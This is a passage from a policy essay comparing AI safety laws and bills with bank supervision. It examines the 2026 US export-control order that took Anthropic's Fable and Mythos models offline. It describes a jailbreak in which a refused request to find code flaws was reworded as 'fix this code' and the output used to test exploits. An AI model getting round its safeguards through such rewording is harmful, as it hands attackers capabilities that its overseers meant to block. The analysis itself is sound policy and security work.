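Legislators have started to write the kind of powers that Rasser found missing. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. The European Commission can order a model off the market. In Congress, three proposals would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model, but none had become law by early December 2026. They differ on which official decides, what that official must show before acting, what the official can order, and how the company can contest the order.

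### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the nearest thing in current law to an open-ended safety standard for AI developers. The standard covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Systemic risks are those that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, affecting public health, security or fundamental rights, among other things. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, supplies some of the detail, but a developer can decline to sign it and show compliance in another way.

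The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. In the earlier example, where a developer cut its biological-weapon testing from three weeks to two days, the Commission could demand the test logs. If the logs were insufficient, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code. If that evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission could require the developer to add safeguards.

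So the Commission cannot demand new safeguards just because the testing looks hasty. It has to do its own evaluation first. But it could treat the two-day test as a breach of the duty to test properly, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is

3% × €20 billion = €600 million.

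Article 93 lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", without repeating the requirement of a serious and substantiated concern. Read literally, this is the vaguest condition in the article, which is odd for its strongest power. EU courts require measures to be proportionate, though, so the Commission would probably need strong evidence anyway. The Act calls all these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one.

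Before making a decision, the Commission normally gives the developer its reasons and a chance to reply. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Afterwards, the developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which can annul it and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge doesn't suspend the decision unless the court orders a suspension.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers apply only from 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission also has no permanent teams inside the companies. It has broad powers to request information, but it has to know when to use them, and bank examiners often learn that by working on site.

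### California and New York

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should be required to implement and publish safety frameworks. California acted first with SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. In his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, state senator Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, presented it as a transparency measure built on the principle "trust, but verify".

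The statutory text on Counsel Stack defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The size of the risk doesn't trigger any power to intervene. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish what the law requires, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer in the example had promised three weeks of biological testing, testing for only two days would be a violation. If it had promised "appropriate" testing, the attorney general would have a much weaker case, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

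New York came closer to an open-ended standard like "unsafe or unsound". The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments with the legislature that dropped the ban and left a disclosure law close to California's. Wiener's earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and the state later enacted disclosure requirements instead.

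The amendments gave New York a limited supervisor, an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers. Developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The office can write regulations and will publish annual reports, but it can't order a developer to delay a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a developer can defend itself in an ordinary court.

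New York's choice of the Department of Financial Services is the most direct borrowing from bank supervision in any of these laws. The department's staff know how to question reluctant companies. But its powers over banks come from banking law, and the RAISE Act doesn't extend them to AI developers. Developers may also be wary of the department's informal advice, because the National Rifle Association accused it of pressuring insurers when Maria Vullo ran it.

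California may go beyond disclosure requirements. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline safety standards, independent testing during training and deployment, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems work on building better AI systems. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January.

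### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute writes in *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026). The bill text from Trahan's office defines "imminent" only as "present or impending". Lawyers would soon argue over whether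 a 5% chance of disaster next month is "impending", much as they could argue over "likely" in the new banking rule.

The company gets better procedural protection than a bank gets against most informal demands. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but it lasts at most about 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding. The company is entitled to an expedited hearing at which the government bears the burden of proof, and the secretary must lift the order once the risk has passed. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, adds that the attorney general could enforce orders in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to move quickly. Wilful violations could bring ten years in prison. Civil penalties run to $10 million a day, so a developer that ignored a provisional order for its full term could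 owe

45 × $10 million = $450 million.

The July bill would do little about the developer that rushed its biological tests. A short test is a reason to worry but hardly evidence of an imminent catastrophe, so the secretary could not order a longer one. American bank supervisors also lacked intermediate remedies before 1966. The secretary could at least restrict a model instead of suspending it, but either step would require a finding of imminent catastrophe.

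Parshall thinks the secretary might also lack the information to act. The largest developers, roughly five companies, must hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This private body assesses them continuously and must refer an imminent danger to the government within 72 hours. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, but no official has to pass the reports to the secretary. The new Under Secretary who receives them has no power to subpoena documents or question staff. A commerce secretary under the July bill could therefore have too little evidence, unlike SVB's supervisors, who had plenty but were slow to use their powers.

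The bill also takes power away from the government. Parshall reads section 8 as the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. On that reading, the bill would have affected the Commerce Department's use of export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Supporters still wanted changes. Bullock called the bill by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but said it had flaws to fix (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They're Saying*). AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, asked that state laws stay in place until the federal replacements were ready. The bill's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. For that reason, Bullock (2026) judged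 the draft harmful on balance in *Congress Should Do Something*, although he thought it the best federal framework so far. The July bill limited the override to transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

According to Bureau of AI, Trahan's revision adds an Office of AI Security, wider incident reporting and civil penalties for near misses, and reportedly guarantees verification organisations a place inside the companies. That access would address part of Parshall's complaint, but the penalties could give developers a reason to hide near misses if they punish the near miss itself and not the failure to report it. Parshall points to aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss almost always escape discipline and so have little reason to hide one.

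### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (press release, Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, the bill would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. In September, Schiff had argued that the law should require independent monitors inside every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

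Licensing shifts the losses from delay onto the developer. The July FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model while officials are still collecting evidence, but the MONITOR Act makes it wait. If a developer expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model and officials hold it for 30 days over a disputed test, the developer loses $600 million even if it wins the dispute. It will therefore accept almost any condition that costs less. Bank supervisors get similar leverage from merger approvals, but AI developers need approval more often because they release new models every few months.

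The SAFE AI Act is closer to bank supervision than the other two. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because it would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used internally or publicly. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

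The government's testing agency, CAISI, could require a company to specify and keep to limits "on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research. These powers resemble the power to set a capital requirement for a single bank, because officials could presumably set a stricter limit for a developer with weaker controls. Unlike capital, growth in capabilities has no agreed unit, so CAISI would have to choose one before it could tell whether a company was within its limit.

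An embedded evaluator would be well placed to catch the two-day biological test and could run a longer one without a finding of imminent danger. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until September 2028. The emergency power would take effect almost at once. Jacobs says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bureau of AI objects that nobody has specified what evidence would meet such a test. The criticism is fair for emergencies, when officials have no time to work out a definition, but less so for routine supervision, where they can refine one case by case.

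The table compares the main instruments, using the July text of the FRONTIER Act. A company that is denied approval could at least ask a court to review the final decision under federal administrative law, unless Congress provides otherwise.

| Instrument | What triggers action | Who decides | What they can order | Review for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk | European Commission | Information, testing, safeguards, withdrawal, fines | Chance to reply, then EU courts |
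| SB 53 (California) | False statements, missing disclosures or breach of the developer's framework | Attorney general sues; court decides | Fines up to $1 million per violation | Ordinary lawsuit |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Breach of disclosure and reporting duties | Financial regulator oversees; attorney general sues | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Ordinary lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Suspension or restriction for 45 or 90 days | Expedited hearing; government bears the burden |
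| MONITOR Act | Any release of an advanced model | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusal of approval | Default federal rules |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Commerce secretary and CAISI | Blocked release, limits on capability growth, human oversight | Sponsors promise due process; default federal rules |

### Two narrower ideas in Congress

None of the three bills gives officials a general power to correct imprudence, but a Senate draft might come closer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that negotiators want AI companies to owe a duty of care, alongside a federal power to block unsafe models. A duty of care normally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so it could cover hasty testing without any rule on how long tests must last. If an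 agency could enforce the duty before a release, it would work much like the "unsafe or unsound practice" standard, but if only injured people could sue, it would be enforced only after the harm had occurred. Unlike the three bills, the draft would also override state laws.

The blocking powers also depend on developers being able to carry out an order to stop a model. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that handles much technology law, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). A requirement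 like this leaves officials little discretion.

### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

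A closed list of causes is nearly the opposite of bank supervision, which is meant to catch dangers nobody has listed. This list would apparently exclude a model that helped someone make a nerve agent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected policies it had promoted publicly since June.

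Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, but not a general pause. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Applying that rule would require a judgment about whether a model was "much stronger", which a developer racing its competitors would have good reason to dispute.

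David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge usually means that large companies want rules that keep smaller ones out, or that the regulator will come to serve the companies it oversees. The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Permanent evaluators and repeated assessments cost a company with $20 billion of revenue a far smaller share of its revenue than they cost a new rival. But a delay on much stronger models would mainly affect the leading companies, and the July FRONTIER Act, for comparison, imposes its heaviest duties on only about five companies.

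The second meaning is harder to dismiss, and Anthropic's own draft supports it better than Amodei's essay does. Anthropic helped to write the conditions under which the government could block its products, and its draft would let developers pay the people who check them. This doesn't show that the proposals are bad for safety, but it is a good reason for Congress to get the details from someone else.

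### The White House

The administration has acted without waiting for a statute. In October it created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Hashim and colleagues. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's wider framework as a de facto licensing system. When Conner wrote in October, the administration had not published the framework. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, and developers had no public text explaining what standard applied or how to appeal.

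The White House has also considered a body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, and almost every firm that sells securities to the public must join. It writes rules, which the SEC must generally approve, and it examines its members and can fine or expel them. One of its rules requires "high standards of commercial honor", which is at least as open-ended as "unsafe or unsound". A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

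An AI version of FINRA could pay salaries that a government agency can't, and could change its testing rules quickly. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. An AI body might depend on five or six companies for nearly all its income and expertise, and each would be judging its direct competitors. The government would need to keep a serious power to overrule the body, for both practical and legal reasons. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't hold that power alone. Refusing to let a developer release any frontier model would have much the same effect as expulsion, so a government official would probably have to review the refusal before it took effect.

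## What happened when the US government restricted AI models case by case in 2026?

The White House began considering a FINRA-like watchdog for AI after companies complained about two cases that began in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for 18 days. OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Officials had no AI supervision statute to act under in either case.

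### The warning from Amazon

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that wanted to find and repair flaws. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

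According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. A 2 June executive order had announced a voluntary process for developers to share models with officials up to 30 days before release, but the government had not yet set it up.

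Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

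On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy added that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern.

### The order of 12 June

Accounts conflict on the notice Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

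The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a specified export now needs a licence. Until further notice, Anthropic could not provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, without one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have intended the shutdown. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei said on a call that the order meant the model couldn't be out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

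The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters, but it gave no specifics. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The letter's concern about who might obtain the models fits the earlier quarrel over access to Mythos at least as well as it fits Amazon's discovery. That quarrel may explain why the order covered Mythos even though the jailbreak concerned Fable.

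### How serious was the jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. In comments quoted by thezvi, she says the researchers asked Fable to review code for security issues, and it refused. Some of the code had publicly known flaws, and some had flaws the researchers had planted. When they instead asked Fable to "fix this code", it did, and the researchers used several manual steps to turn the result into scripts that tested the repairs.

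A hacker could use the same method on someone else's software, comparing the repaired version with the original to see where the flaw had been. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But it tested eight other models and found that all of them, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order kept Chinese intelligence from using Fable 5 for something a Chinese model could already do.

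The government could reply that the example matters even though it was harmless, because a safeguard failed and the model behind it could do far worse. Someone who can get past the safeguards for a trivial task might also do so for a serious one. thezvi sensibly proposes testing this argument by checking whether the trick lets someone use Fable to exploit a real flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. Neither side seems to have published such a test.

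A senior White House official said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico story relayed by We Got This Covered. The verification doesn't settle much, since Anthropic agreed that Fable had produced the output and disputed only whether it gave attackers anything new. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Another official told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because none of them surpassed Mythos. That would justify treating Mythos differently, but it doesn't explain the alarm over a trick that only got Fable to do what weaker models could do.

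### How the order ended

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, called the order a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the company refused. The administration can also fairly claim to have acted quickly, about a day after Jassy's warning, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were still preparing an agreement when the bank failed. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting a week for better evidence could have allowed serious harm, and a mistaken ban is much easier to reverse than a cyberattack.

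On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate when it issued the order. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, and this drawback outweighs the benefit if the original gap was as minor as Anthropic says.

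According to Lutnick's withdrawal letter, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for reimposing them and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to new models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

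### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto uses Fable, the model stays on its server and only the question and answer travel. Commerce therefore had to treat access to the model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls unless the user receives technology or source code. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

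The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, under a rule that treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question doesn't "release" a model, because the user never sees its code or weights. Commerce could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a vast number of questions. The essay replies that the same rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

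Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal framework "facially plausible". He discusses a theory that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. But he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricts the models as a whole and doesn't specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone build. Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

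The two provisions Commerce cited fit the order badly. One allows a licence requirement when an export might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied worldwide. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has regularly used "is informed" letters for chip exports to China, where they concern particular customers.

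The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the provision's interagency and public-notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one (S&P Global (2026)). That may be true of such letters in general, but it doesn't address the process attached to this provision.

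The Commerce Department had the strongest case for restricting employees who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein notes that that restriction could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department's case was weakest for restricting ordinary users, who were most of the people affected.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual federal law on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers. Anthropic had a respectable argument that officials had exceeded their powers, but suing could have wrecked the negotiations, so it complied and bargained. Banks make a similar choice when they accept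 a supervisory finding they think is wrong.

### OpenAI's Sol

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the generation of models that includes Sol, only to a small group of partners. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, OpenAI also made "significant changes" before releasing Sol. OpenAI objected that the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The report doesn't describe the changes, so it is impossible to judge whether OpenAI was right.

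OpenAI's case is closer to everyday bank supervision than Anthropic's is. Officials privately asked OpenAI for a correction, and the company made it despite disagreeing. But a bank would usually have a written finding that its examiners had to justify under a published standard, and it could appeal within the agency. OpenAI had no published standard to cite, and it had just seen its main rival lose its best products overnight.

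The executive order of 2 June disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But in July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process, so a developer would be unwise to treat that process as optional.

### The Pentagon dispute in court

The courts have ruled on an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. After the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The designation, which no American company had received before, prevents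 contractors from using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". Lin found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its own model.

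On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute were enough evidence that Claude might be unreliable in military operations. The statute defines a supply chain risk with words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a trade group's critical account, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. A supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract can therefore qualify as a supply chain risk. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

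These cases are an imperfect guide to an order like the one in June, because a government normally has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to stop a company from selling to everyone else. Still, they suggest that a developer can't predict how closely a court will examine a national security claim. The D.C. Circuit's approach is also very different from the narrow reading of "unsafe or unsound" in *Gulf Federal*.

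How quickly courts act may matter more than either interpretation. Lin's decision came almost six months after the designation, while the June order lasted only 18 days. The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's access to AI during a war (MeriTalk). A court would probably weigh similar interests if a developer asked it to suspend an order against its model.

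### The June order and a bank order compared

The nearest thing in banking to the June order is the temporary cease-and-desist order, which also binds a company before any hearing.

| Step | Temporary order against a bank | June order against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | An unsafe practice or legal violation, likely to cause serious harm before the main case ends | Unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, foreign military intelligence |
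| Findings | The agency must determine that the harm is likely and serve charges that state the facts | The letter asserted the risk without giving specific facts |
| Notice | None required before the order takes effect | 90 minutes, or several hours on the government's account |
| Review | The bank has 10 days to ask a district court to suspend the order; a hearing on the charges follows | No hearing; court review limited mainly to constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers |
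| Duration | Until the main case ends, unless the agency or a court lifts it sooner | "Until further notice"; it lasted 18 days |

Anthropic's complaint about short notice is its weakest objection when compared with bank supervision, because a bank might get no warning. A bank could also wait longer for relief. If a regulator had served a bank with charges and a temporary order on 12 June, the hearing would normally have begun between 12 July and 11 August, after Anthropic's models were available again.

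The lack of findings matters more. A bank regulator would have had to set out facts showing that serious harm was likely within the next few months. Anthropic could then have answered with its tests of the eight other models and, by 22 June, asked a district court to suspend the order. It might well have lost, because judges tend to defer to officials in an emergency, but the officials would have had to name a particular danger in writing.

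A bank regulator can also choose a remedy that fits the problem, such as stopping one dangerous line of lending. A suitable AI statute could have let officials order Anthropic to block the "fix this code" trick within a week while Fable stayed available for everything else. Commerce was using its export powers, so it restricted foreigners' access. Anthropic couldn't identify which users were foreign, so it shut out Americans as well.

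### What a supervisory statute would change

Rozenshtein concluded that Congress needs to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The episode supports both positions. Officials had to stretch an export law to deal with a safeguard they distrusted, and neither Anthropic nor its rivals could find out what would satisfy those officials.

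The case is much weaker evidence against giving supervisors discretion under their own statute. Most of the faults came from the law Commerce used, which has no test for an unsafe model and allows little review. The government and Anthropic had also been fighting for months. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and said it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Relations this bad could distort decisions under almost any law, and a single case can't show how officials would treat a developer they had no quarrel with.

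The most basic mistake, if it was one, was treating a routine coding request as a national emergency, and a statute might not have prevented that. Examiners who already knew Fable's safeguards could have checked Amazon's report quickly, but the Commerce Department did have technical staff at CAISI. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He did not say whether anyone at CAISI had read Amazon's report before Lutnick signed the letter.

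## Could "unsafe or unsound" be given a meaning for AI developers?

Congress could base a test for unsafe AI models on the banking phrase "unsafe or unsound." Under the Horne standard, the phrase covers conduct that is contrary to accepted standards of prudence and could lead to abnormal risk or loss. To apply that standard to AI, officials would have to know what prudence requires, whose losses count and how likely those losses must be.

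A hypothetical developer tested each of its last four models for six weeks before release. The most recent fell just short of being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer now plans to release a stronger model after five days of testing. It will run its automated tests but skip the trial in which people with no training in biology try to follow the model's advice. Its competitors still test for about six weeks, and no rule sets a minimum.

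### Is there an accepted standard of prudence?

Developers and governments broadly agree on what safe practice involves. All nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes that CSIS compared call for a developer to publish a safety framework, assess its models' risks and reduce them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research group that tests AI models, finds that companies also generally intend to test their models during training and both before and after deployment. A developer that did no safety testing would plainly fall short of these shared expectations.

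Some well-known companies fall short of it too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework. An American supervisor could still treat frameworks as accepted practice in the United States, since the large developers there have them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores involve judgment and cover only what companies have written down, so a company might be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

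The criterion most relevant to the shortened test is how often a company promises to evaluate its models. Naver, a South Korean company, promised evaluations every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Anthropic also set fixed intervals. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion. Most companies were also vague about what result should worry them. They used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (real help to an attacker) without saying how much help is meaningful.

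Companies disagree about what counts as a disaster. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's threshold was more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion of damage, while OpenAI's main safety policy defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice, so the difference between its two thresholds comes at least partly from the law.

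The EU code provides only part of a common standard, because each developer chooses its own thresholds for acceptable risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), developers are expected to set "clear and measurable thresholds" and explain how they use them. They must then decide whether to proceed with a model based on whether its risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). A supervisor could therefore use the code to judge a developer with no threshold imprudent, but it gives less help with a developer whose threshold is too lax.

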